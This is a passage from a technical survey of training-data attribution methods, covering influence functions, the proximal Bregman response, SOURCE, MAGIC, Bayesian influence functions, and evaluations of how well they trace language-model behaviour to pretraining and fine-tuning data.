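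A model with a single weight θ, which always predicts the same number, shows how the estimate can be wrong. Fitting it to 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)² gives θ = 4, the mean, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. If the observable is θ itself, the formula predicts that removing 10 will change it by 6 × (−¼) = −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

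The estimate is too small because the formula uses the curvature of all four examples, and removing 10 takes away a quarter of it. Dividing −1.5 by the remaining 0.75 gives exactly −2. The same error appears if 10 has weight w and the other numbers have weight 1. The fit is then (6 + 10w)/(3 + w), a curve whose slope is 1.5 at w = 1 and about 2.7 at w = 0, but the influence function approximates it with a straight line of slope 1.5.

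For the mean of n numbers, the estimate is (n − 1)/n times the true value, so the error is negligible in a large dataset. The error can still be large when one example supplies most of the curvature in some direction. In the two-weight model, a single input in a million supplied all the curvature along b. If the model fits that input perfectly, the input's gradient is zero and the formula gives it no influence. But if the model were trained without that input, nothing would push b to the same value. The formula could miss the influence of a memorized passage in the same way.

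### What the inverse Hessian contributes

Suppose that in the two-weight model both gradients are 0.02 along each of a and b. The sharp direction a contributes 0.02²/100 = 0.000004 to the product, while the flat direction b contributes 0.02²/0.01 = 0.04, ten thousand times as much. Koh and Liang explain that moving the weights along a flat direction barely raises the loss on the other training examples, so one example can move the weights a long way.

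In a classifier that told handwritten ones from sevens, leaving out the inverse Hessian made every training image of a seven seem to help the model recognize a test image of a seven, because pixel values are never negative. Including it showed that many of the sevens were harmful. The size of the training gradient also matters. In logistic regression, the kind of model used here, the gradient shrinks as the fit improves, so the examples the model fits worst tend to have the most influence.

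A second case from Koh and Liang is closer to an audit. They trained a logistic regression to predict which diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the training data. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The cause was not clear from the model's coefficients, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one marking children. But when Koh and Liang computed influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had scores 30 to 40 times as large as that of the next most influential patient.

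The same formula can estimate the effect of altering a training example if one replaces ∇ℓ with the new version's gradient minus the old version's. Koh and Liang used this to make imperceptible changes to training photographs, then retrained a classifier of dogs and fish. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the prediction on 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, and changing ten flipped all but one. This is good causal evidence that the scores correctly predict the direction of an effect, though only for a simple case, because Koh and Liang retrained just the network's last layer.

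### Damping and the proximal Bregman response

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a true minimum, that the Hessian has an inverse, and that training has a single solution. Neural networks generally violate all three assumptions. Developers stop training early, so ∇L is not zero. The Hessian has zero or negative eigenvalues. Many settings of the weights fit the data equally well. In the network with one input weight w₁ and one output weight w₂, every pair with w₁w₂ = 1 fits perfectly, and the formula does not determine which pair a new training run would reach.

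The usual remedy is damping, which adds λ to every eigenvalue. This is equivalent to adding a penalty of ½λ times the squared distance from the trained weights, so it limits how far the weights move. With λ = 1, the estimated effect of removing the number 10 from the set of four shrinks from −1.5 to −0.75.

Koh and Liang tested the damped influence function on a small image classifier with 2,616 weights that had not converged after 500,000 steps. The correlation between predicted and actual changes in loss was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. However, they measured the actual changes by removing an image and continuing training from the trained weights, which keeps the model near the solution it has already found.

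Results were much worse when others retrained from scratch. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on handwritten digits, deleted one random example at a time, and compared influence estimates with the change in test loss. They did this for 20 examples per network, so the individual rank correlations below are noisy, but the pattern is clear.

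| Network | Retrained from the initial weights | Retrained from the trained weights | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues split the disagreement with leave-one-out retraining into five parts:

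- The influence function describes a small move away from the trained weights, while a new run from the initial weights may reach a different solution.
- Damping penalizes distance from the trained weights, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
- If the original training stopped early, retraining also improves the fit to all the other examples. Had the fit to 1, 2, 3 and 10 stopped at 3, removing 10 and training to the end would change it by −1. But training to the end with all four numbers would have changed it by +1, so the removal itself accounts for −2.
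- The formula replaces a curve with a straight line, which is the whole of the error in the four-number example.
- Methods such as LiSSA only approximate the product with the inverse.

The first three accounted for most of the disagreement in every neural network Bae and colleagues tested. In most of these networks, the errors from the straight-line approximation and the approximate inverse were at least ten times smaller. They concluded that the formula gives a fairly accurate estimate of a different quantity, which they called the proximal Bregman response.

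In plain words, one takes the finished model and pushes it to do worse on a single example. At the same time, one holds it to its current predictions on the training data and keeps its weights close to where they are. The proximal Bregman response is the set of weights at which these pressures balance. In symbols, it minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − εℓ(θ) + ½λ‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the trained weights and ε is 1/n for a full removal. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ measures how far the output on example i has moved from the trained model's output. For squared error and cross-entropy, this term has the same effect as training on the model's own predictions in place of the true labels. The trained weights are therefore a minimum of the objective at ε = 0 by construction, even if training stopped early.

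Differentiating this solution at ε = 0 gives (G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, where G is the Gauss-Newton matrix. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses influence scores to weight the examples for steering a model's activations, also points out that the damped formula is the exact influence on this other response.

 *Steering by Influence* adds that the curvature correction favours examples specific to one concept over those that disturb the model broadly.

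In the four-number example with no damping, the response is 2, the same as the leave-one-out fit. With λ = 1, the response is about 3.14, a change of −0.86, which is close to the damped estimate of −0.75 and far from the true change of −2. The high correlations in the last column of the table therefore confirm that the formula approximates the quantity it was redesigned to approximate, but they are not evidence that deleting an example would have prevented a behaviour.

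Bae and colleagues argue that the response is good enough for finding influential or mislabelled examples, which seems reasonable if a person then reads the examples the scores identify. Showing that the model would behave differently without a document still requires retraining. The only language models they tested were two-layer transformers. For these models, the largest part of the disagreement came from stopping training early, which is also normal for large models.

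In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights, using the proximal Bregman response to define influence. Each query consists of a prompt and a completion. In one, a user asks an assistant about its objective function and the assistant talks of maximizing its expected utility. Under that definition, the scores estimate how strongly each training sequence supports the assistant's reply.

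Later methods have covered more data. According to *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, TrackStar has been applied to 160 billion tokens of pretraining text for a model with 8 billion weights, and its stored gradients can take up 87 terabytes. The 2022 survey of errors also applies to these methods, since a larger index does not change what the formula estimates. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, likewise presents the proximal Bregman response as motivated by the original formula's poor performance.

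### Differentiating through the training run

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it cannot reflect when an example appeared in training. Unrolled differentiation treats the whole training run as one calculation and differentiates the result with respect to the weight given to an example. If the example appears in a batch of size B at learning rate η, it moves the model's weights by −(η/B)∇ℓ. Each later step multiplies this change by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian on that step's batch.

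Training soon erases an example's effect in sharp directions, but does so much more slowly in flat ones. In the two-weight model with a learning rate of 0.005, each step halves a disturbance along the sharp direction a, because 1 − 0.005 × 100 = 0.5. Each step shrinks a disturbance along the flat direction b by only 0.005%. After 1,000 steps, the disturbance along a has vanished, while 95% of the one along b remains.

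Exact unrolling needs the weights from every step, which take up a lot of memory. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, developed a cheaper version called SOURCE. It divides the run into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, a direction with curvature σ gets the multiplier

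(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

where the undamped influence function has 1/σ. With η = 0.005 and K = 1,000, the multiplier for b is about 4.9 instead of 100, because 1,000 steps are too few to bring b anywhere near its minimum.

Damping can approximate the effect of the limited length of training. The multiplier is close to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK), which here gives λ = 0.2 and a value of 4.8 for b. A developer can therefore calculate a suitable amount of damping from the learning rate and the number of steps.

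SOURCE can also separate the stages of training. When a developer trains on one dataset and then fine-tunes on another, the second stage multiplies the effect of a first-stage example by e^(−ηKσ) in each direction, with the curvature σ now measured on the second dataset. Fine-tuning should therefore preserve whatever the first stage stored in directions where the loss on the fine-tuning data is flat.

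Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with 560,000 to 120 million weights, using six checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) grouped into three segments. This takes about six times as much computation as ordinary influence functions with EK-FAC. SOURCE predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data better than the other methods when each used a single model. When scores were averaged over ten models, it did best on every task except one image dataset.

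SOURCE had the clearest advantage where it should in theory, on models trained for only three passes over partly mislabelled data. There it did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn, a simpler method that uses no curvature. For the removal of a single example, the correlations of all the methods dropped sharply. Chance differences between training runs can easily outweigh the effect of so small a change.

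### Exact influence for one run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, removed these chance differences by fixing the initial weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. They then computed the exact derivative of the observable with respect to the weight of every training example. The calculation runs backwards:

1. Take the gradient of the observable with respect to the final weights.
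2. Go back one training step. Record how much each example in that batch contributed through the step, and carry the gradient back to the weights before it.
3. Repeat until the start of training, and add up each example's contributions.

The backward pass needs the intermediate weights in reverse order. The REPLAY algorithm saves only some of them and recovers the rest by rerunning training from the nearest earlier checkpoint. *GUILD* (2026) explains this procedure and uses MAGIC to weigh the recorded trajectories from which a policy learns. Exact unrolling had previously reached models with about 300,000 weights. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) introduced REPLAY and applied such derivatives to models with up to 2 billion weights.

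Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the training data, retrained, and compared the predicted losses with the actual ones. For ResNet-9, a small image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, the correlation was 0.97, and existing methods did no better than guessing. The Gemma-2B result covers only fine-tuning data, because they fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The predictions were less accurate when they removed as much as 20% of the data, because a straight-line prediction gets worse as the dataset moves further from the original.

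The comparison is slightly unfair to the older methods, which are designed to predict the average over many runs rather than the outcome of one. Still, the result shows that linear predictions can work very well in neural networks. The weak scores of other methods must come largely from their approximations and the randomness of training.

MAGIC has two practical drawbacks. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and training must be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data weights cause only small changes in the derivative. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but MAGIC then cannot trace behaviour to the data used in those steps.

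In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduced the computation needed for many queries. Differentiation is linear, so one backward pass can return the influence on any weighted sum of queries. They choose a few informative sums and use these to estimate the influence on each query, with one additional forward pass for each sum. One version, MAGE, is designed to recover the influence scores themselves, and another, SPELL, is designed to predict the results of retraining. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights, each did better at its own task than the available alternatives with the same number of backward passes.

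An outside auditor can hardly use any of these methods. MAGIC requires the initial weights, the exact order of the training data and the training code, and SOURCE requires checkpoints and learning rates. Ordinary influence functions need only the final weights and the training data.

### When the same data give different models

Because MAGIC fixes all the random choices in training, it estimates only how one run would have changed. A developer who retrains with a new seed (the number that sets the random choices) gets a different run. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) therefore ask how a dataset affects the whole distribution of models that training could produce.

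An example can change that distribution without changing its average. Suppose every run on the full data produces a model that gives a certain answer half the time. Without one example, half the runs produce a model that always gives the answer, and the other half produce a model that never does. The average is 50% in both cases, so a method that predicts only averages would give the example a score of zero. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also showed that influence functions arise as a limit of unrolled differentiation in this setting, without assuming that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest level). This justifies the formula for neural networks better than the original derivation does.

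### Sampling nearby weights

The Bayesian influence function also works with a distribution of models, but it doesn't need a new training run for each one. Kreer, Wu and colleagues set it out in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*. They consider weights w near the trained weights θˢ and give each setting a probability proportional to

exp(−Σᵢ βᵢℓᵢ(w) − ½γ‖w − θˢ‖²).

Here βᵢ is the weight of training example i, normally 1, and γ controls how closely the samples stay to the trained model. Settings with a low loss are more likely. Differentiating the average of the observable with respect to βᵢ gives

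dE[φ]/dβᵢ = −(E[ℓᵢφ] − E[ℓᵢ]E[φ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where E stands for the average over the sampled weights. The influence is thus minus the covariance between the loss on the example and the observable. If small random changes to the weights tend to raise the loss on a passage and the loss on an answer together, then more training on the passage should make the answer more likely.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with γ = 0, this method also predicts a change of −1.5 for removing 10. In general, the first term of its expansion is the damped influence function with γ as the damping. The later terms could matter for memorized text. The perfectly fitted input along b has a gradient of zero, so its ordinary influence on its own loss is zero. But its loss still changes with b, and its Bayesian influence on its own loss is −½ when γ = 0.

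The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Run the model on all candidate training examples and all queries, and record the losses.
3. Compute the average gradient ḡ on a random batch. Change the weights by −(s/2)(Nḡ + γ(w − θˢ)), where s is the step size and N sets how strongly the data count, and add random noise with variance s.
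4. Repeat many times, usually in several independent chains, and calculate the covariances from the recorded losses.

The settings N and γ affect what the method measures because γ/N acts as damping on the average loss. In their main retraining test, Kreer and colleagues used N = 200 and γ = 10,000, a damping of 50, while their EK-FAC comparison used 10⁻⁸. At a damping of 50, the sampling can correct for curvature only in very sharp directions.

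That test used 400 samples and a ResNet-9 with about 2 million weights. Kreer and colleagues retrained the network 100 times on random subsets of CIFAR-10 and repeated the experiment five times. The Bayesian scores predicted the retrained losses about as well as EK-FAC, slightly better with little data and slightly worse with more. Both beat TRAK and plain gradient dot products. But the scores varied substantially with the random seed. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that either the measure is unreliable or influence functions in general miss the true effect of individual examples.

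The method did worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M, which has 14 million weights, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia texts. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, its best result from a wide search over settings, while EK-FAC scored 0.221 and plain dot products 0.198. All three figures have standard deviations above 0.1, so the ranking is uncertain, but the results are no evidence that sampling improves attribution in language models. Kreer and colleagues blame the sampler and expect better settings to close the gap.

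The two methods can also give opposite results about whether a training example helps or harms a prediction. Kreer and colleagues traced an image classifier's prediction for a photograph of a lemon. Training images of oranges were scored as helpful by sampling but harmful by EK-FAC. They suggest that both results may be right, because oranges could help the model recognize fruit in general while making it harder to tell one fruit from another. An auditor would need to know which of these effects a score measures before removing any data.

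The compute required depends on the number of candidate training examples. EK-FAC must first fit curvature matrices, which took up 41 GiB of disk space for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. The Bayesian method has no such step. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about a hundred times faster on the largest Pythia models, although Kreer and colleagues did not check the scores on those models by retraining. That comparison also includes all of EK-FAC's fitting time, even though later queries could reuse the fit. On the small ResNet-9, EK-FAC was five times faster.

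Sampling takes a lot of compute when the list of candidates is long, because each sample requires running the model on each candidate. With the 2,000 samples from the speed test, a million training sequences would need 2 billion runs. The method suits an auditor who already has a short list of suspect documents. A single set of samples then gives the influence of every word in those documents on every word of the answer. In a Pythia model, for instance, the method linked "She" to the French "elle" and "3" to "three".

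Since the method doesn't require a minimum, it also works at any point during training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) uses it at successive checkpoints to test whether a rewritten training response is more closely tied to a target behaviour than the original. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses the same covariances to detect anomalous behaviour, including backdoors.

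## How accurate are influence scores in language models?

Researchers test influence scores in three ways. They retrain models on altered data and compare the results with those predicted from the scores. They pick behaviours whose source in the training data they already know and check whether the scores identify it. They also repeat training with different random seeds and check whether the scores change. A method can pass one test and fail another. Scores can be identical across seeds and still be wrong, and a keyword search may find the document that states a fact even if the model learned the fact elsewhere.

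### Agreement with retraining

The most direct test compares the scores with leave-one-out effects. Because chance differences between training runs easily hide the effect of a single document, many papers instead drop a large part of the data at once and report the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which dates from the 2023 paper on TRAK. It takes four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all of the same size (often half).
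2. Train a model on each subset and record the observable, such as the loss on one answer.
3. Add up the influence scores of the examples in each subset. The sum is the prediction for that subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between predictions and recorded values across the subsets, then average it over all the queries.

Suppose documents A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0 for making an answer more likely. Adding these scores gives predictions of 6, 5 and 2 for the subsets AB, AC and BD. If retraining puts AC first, AB second and BD last, the rank correlation is 0.5. The LDS measures how well the scores order large random groups, not the share of attributions that are right, so a method can do fairly well on it while misjudging individual documents.

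Chance differences between runs lower the LDS even for a perfect method. In its definition, the recorded value is an average over training randomness, but each additional run takes more compute. If V is the variance that the choice of subset causes, N the variance between runs on the same subset, and K the number of runs per subset, then for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation

measured correlation = true correlation × √(V / (V + N/K)).

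With N equal to V and one run per subset, perfect predictions would score only 0.71. Four runs per subset would raise the score to 0.89. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) derives corrections for retraining noise and converts them to rank correlations by assuming that predictions and outcomes are jointly Gaussian. Some of the low scores in the literature, such as EK-FAC's 0.394 on GPT-2 small, may partly reflect this noise.

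Most groups don't have the compute to retrain even GPT-2 small a hundred times for each new method. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses 100 half-size subsets of the training data and the losses from retraining on them, which the developers of the Kronfluence software published. It estimates uncertainty by resampling the subsets 1,000 times.

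The LDS also assumes that the effects of documents add up. Suppose a model gives an answer only if it has seen at least one of the documents A₁ and A₂ and at least one of B₁ and B₂. Four of the six ways to keep two of these documents produce the answer. The documents play identical roles, so they should get equal scores, but equal scores predict the same result for all six subsets. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a similar case where predicting the outcome for each subset directly gives a correlation of one. Duplicates cause a similar problem for leave-one-out tests, because deleting one of two copies of a passage may change nothing.

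### Doubts from image classifiers

Koh and Liang's good results for a network with about 2,600 weights encouraged people to expect the same from larger ones. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found that accuracy depended heavily on the network and how it was trained. They first tested a network trained on flower measurements, which was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between the scores and the results of retraining was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also reduced it.

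Larger classifiers generally did worse. On handwritten digits, the correlation was 0.87 for the small network from Koh and Liang's experiment but 0.22 for ResNet-50, which has 50 layers. These figures come from a favourable choice of images: the test image with the highest loss and its 40 most influential training images. In the small digit classifier, the correlation fell sharply when Basu and colleagues chose training images with lower influence scores. Weight decay did not reliably help, and on CIFAR-10 three of the five networks did better without it.

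Basu and colleagues thought curvature was part of the explanation, because it grew with depth and made the formula's straight-line approximation worse. Bae and colleagues later found that this error was usually minor, and that the formula estimates the proximal Bregman response instead of the effect of deletion. The two groups also disagree about how to measure the true effect of deletion. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from the trained weights gave similar results to retraining from scratch, but in Bae and colleagues' image classifiers the two methods gave quite different correlations.

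*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the fragility experiments, including their validation procedures as well as the formula. An experiment by Basu and colleagues on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million training images, shows why the procedures need examining. The correlations were below 0.15, but training the same model for two more passes with every image included lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. The effect of removing a single image was unlikely to be noticeable against a change that large, so Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups of images instead.

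Linear predictions can be very accurate in deep networks, as MAGIC's were. But the failures show that the ordinary formula, applied only to the final weights, can't be relied on to predict the effect of deleting one example.

### Stability across random seeds

An auditor also wants to know whether a document would still rank highly if the developer had trained with another seed. *f-INE* (2025) measures how much an example's score varies across seeds using the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean. If an example scores 1, 2 and 3 with three seeds, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 1 and the coefficient is 0.5. If it scores −1, 0.5 and 2, the coefficient is 3, and whether the example appears to help or harm depends on the seed.

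The *f-INE* method uses hypothesis testing to account for randomness in training. Averaged over the full dataset, its coefficient was 64% lower than LESS's, an earlier gradient-based method. The comparison used only three seeds. Stability also doesn't establish accuracy, since a method that ranked documents by length would produce the same ranking with every seed.

Even with the weights held fixed, two implementations of the same formula can rank documents differently. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compared one version of K-FAC that simplifies the query gradients with others that compress the gradients by random projection. The rank correlations between them were only 0.20 to 0.75, measured on just 16 queries for each of four grammatical constructions. All the versions still found the right kind of sentence about equally often. It seems safer to draw conclusions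 from the kinds of documents near the top of a ranking than from any one document's exact rank.

### Poor results in fine-tuned language models

Retrieval tests avoid retraining by assuming that certain examples are the influential ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to Llama 2 and Mistral chat models with 7 billion weights, fine-tuned with LoRA. In one test, the fine-tuning data mixed 20 harmful requests that had compliant answers with 230 harmless examples. Fine-tuning on this mix made Llama 2 comply with 90% of new harmful requests.

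They then checked how often each method ranked a harmful training example as the most influential for a harmful answer. For Llama 2, LiSSA did so 0.3% of the time, and DataInf, a faster approximation designed for LoRA, did so 7.3% of the time. Comparing the model's internal activations on the two texts, which requires no gradients, succeeded 97.7% of the time. They also tested how well each method identified training examples from the same class as a test example. On sentences that called for one of ten grammatical transformations, the influence methods scored 14% to 39% with Llama 2, while activation similarity scored 100%. On arithmetic problems, all the methods scored at least 98%.

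Li and colleagues offered three explanations.

- **Approximation.** When most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero, damping makes the inverse look like a multiple of the identity matrix, so the curvature has little effect on the scores. This is true in flat directions but not in sharp ones. With an eigenvalue of 100 and a damping of 0.1, the correct multiplier is about 0.01 and the identity version gives 10. Still, LiSSA performed almost exactly like a plain gradient dot product in these experiments, so it was evidently making little use of curvature.
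- **Convergence.** The accuracy of the scores rose and fell during fine-tuning, while activation similarity worked well throughout.
- **Definition.** Fine-tuning on harmful data moved the weights about as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, but only the harmful data made the model comply. From this they concluded that changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour.

The last argument is weak because an influence function multiplies the change in the weights by the gradient of the observable. The result depends on which direction the weights move, not just how far, as it did for a and b in the two-weight model.

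A simpler explanation may be that some harmless examples have large gradients. About 8% of the examples in the harmful-data test were harmful, so picking one at random would have beaten LiSSA's 0.3%. This suggests that LiSSA systematically ranked harmless examples at the top of nearly every list. A training example with a large gradient gets a large dot product with many queries, even unrelated ones, and the formula that Li and colleagues give doesn't correct for this.

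They also fine-tuned new models on only the examples each method selected. On the emotion and grammar tasks, the examples chosen by activation similarity produced better models. This is evidence against using the influence methods to select training data. However, an example can be good for training a new model without having caused a particular answer in the old one.

### Finding the source of a fact

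In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 8 billion weights on 160 billion tokens of web text. They then used TrackStar to search all 365 million passages of the pretraining corpus for the sources of 5,415 facts. TrackStar rescales each compressed, curvature-corrected gradient to length one, so a passage can't rank highly just because its gradient is large.

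One comparison method was BM25, a keyword search from the 1990s that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model. Another was Gecko, which compares texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning).

Chang and colleagues measured whether a method found passages that state the fact, as judged by a separate language model. They report how often such a passage appeared in the top ten, and the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the first such passage. They also measured the tail-patch score, as in the LoRIF tests, here with one training step on each retrieved passage.

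| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Fact stated in top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| The same, rescaled to length one | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Rescaling the gradients greatly improved the search, which supports the suspicion about Li and colleagues' results. Without rescaling, the search often returned long, irrelevant passages.

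BM25 was much better at finding statements of the fact, but the passages that TrackStar found raised the answer's probability 2.5 times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90%. Chang and colleagues concluded that the text that states a fact is often not the text that most affects the model's prediction.

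The tail-patch score favours gradient methods because it takes a gradient step from the final weights, the same weights at which TrackStar compares gradients. A passage can have a strong effect when the model sees it again at the end of training, even if it contributed little the first time. Conversely, passages that taught the model a very common fact early in training may have almost no gradient left. Chang and colleagues suggest this as one reason TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most frequent facts.

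Many of the other passages had some connection to the answer. For moderately common facts, nearly 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names involved. For a query about one man's native language, the first passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess. Others were plainly noise, such as the advertisement for a podcast about comics that ranked first for a query about the city where Cadillac was founded.

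Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied EK-FAC to two larger models from Cohere's Command R series, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They scored 5 million documents, a sample of 2.5 billion tokens from the pretraining data, and looked for the correct answer in the 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as the year a particular library opened. The models had also answered half of the factual questions wrongly, and there is no particular reason to expect a document with the right answer to influence a wrong one.

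The top documents almost never contained the answers to arithmetic and algebra questions. For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, Ruis and colleagues found answers to individual steps elsewhere in the sample, so the documents were available but ranked low. The top documents often showed the method. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the 35-billion-parameter model's top 100 included code or mathematics that explained how to calculate a slope. A document's influence on one slope question also predicted its influence on others.

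They interpret this to mean that the models learn procedures for reasoning and rely more on specific documents for facts. They acknowledge that the documents that mattered for reasoning may have been so rare that the sample missed them, but they consider this unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They checked EK-FAC by retraining, but only on fine-tuning data, where removing the highest-ranked documents reduced accuracy more than removing random ones. Neither they nor Chang and colleagues removed anything from the pretraining data, so when a statement of a fact ranks low, either the score could be wrong or the model may not have needed the statement.

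### Removing a property and retraining

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues reported the first systematic test that combines retrieval with removal from pretraining data. It works as follows:

1. Find every training sentence with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction, and set these sentences aside.
2. Train one model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without them.
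3. Test both on pairs of sentences that differ only in the property. Keep the pairs that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
4. For these pairs, compute influence scores in the full model and count how many of the top ten training sentences are among those set aside.

The last figure is called precision at ten. Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and scored a sample of 5 million sentences. The models had 125 million weights for the smaller corpora and 356 million for the largest.

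They tested four constructions. The first was "there" with a quantifier ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars"). The second was reflexives ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself"). The third was questions in which the question word must stay with its noun ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"). The fourth was negative polarity items, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation. The table gives results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. GradSim is gradient similarity without curvature.

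| Construction | Accuracy before and after removal | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantifier | 98.1%, 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0%, 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Question word with its noun | 58.7%, 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 75.0%, 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

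K-FAC did best on all four. For facts, TrackStar was slightly ahead, but precision was at most 35% on the main corpus and 26% for a model trained on Wikipedia. This is still far better than chance, since all the sentences removed for facts made up only 0.61% of the main corpus.

BM25 found the right sentences for reflexives every time, but Sindlinger and colleagues had identified those sentences by searching for the pronouns. BM25 roughly matched the best influence method on questions and did worse on the other two constructions. It also did worse on facts, but there the ranking method put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the BM25 score for "Paris is in Germany" from the one for "Paris is in France" leaves only the words "France" and "Germany", so any sentence about France ranks highly. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used the correct sentence alone.

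Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, without comparing it to an alternative. K-FAC did nearly as well this way on "there" and on questions, but much worse on reflexives and polarity items. An auditor tracing a model's answer may therefore need to specify an alternative answer for comparison.

The sentences counted as misses were often related to the property. For the reflexive in "The boy hurt himself", "The boy hurt his knee" gives indirect support because it also links a pronoun to an earlier noun. For polarity items, many misses contained a negation or a polarity item, but not both. For facts in the Wikipedia model, only 19% of K-FAC's top ten sentences contained both names, and 66% contained just one. Some had no verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues blame the rescaling of gradients for these, because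 one name accounts for most of the gradient in a very short sentence. Rescaling thus seems to let in short, irrelevant sentences, although it removes long, irrelevant passages.

The precision figures are uncertain, partly because the filter for questions caught only 62% of the relevant sentences in a hand-checked sample, so some apparent misses may have been correct. The figures also depend on how one decides that a model has learned something. When Sindlinger and colleagues adjusted the models' probabilities for sentence length, K-FAC's precision rose to 46.2% for reflexives and fell to 27.5% for polarity items, for which only eight pairs remained.

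Sindlinger and colleagues also trained each model with a single seed. In the main corpus, 52 facts went from right to wrong after the removal, but 30 went from wrong to right. They attribute those 30 to the removal of competing answers. If chance caused many of the 30 changes instead, it probably caused some of the 52 as well, and those facts may have had no influential sentences to find.

### What does a miss mean?

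When influence scores rank unrelated-looking documents above ones that state the fact, either the scores are wrong or the model learned from the unrelated-looking documents. To tell which, one can remove those documents, retrain, and compare how much the behaviour weakens with how much it weakens when similar documents are removed at random.

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (October 2026), Dai, Zhou and colleagues applied influence scores to grammar. They trained five models with 67 million weights on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, each with a different seed, and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they used EK-FAC to rank all the training sentences by how strongly they supported the model's preference for grammatical sentences. They then discarded every sentence that contained the construction being studied and took the 60,000 highest-ranked of the rest, about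 2.5% of the corpus.

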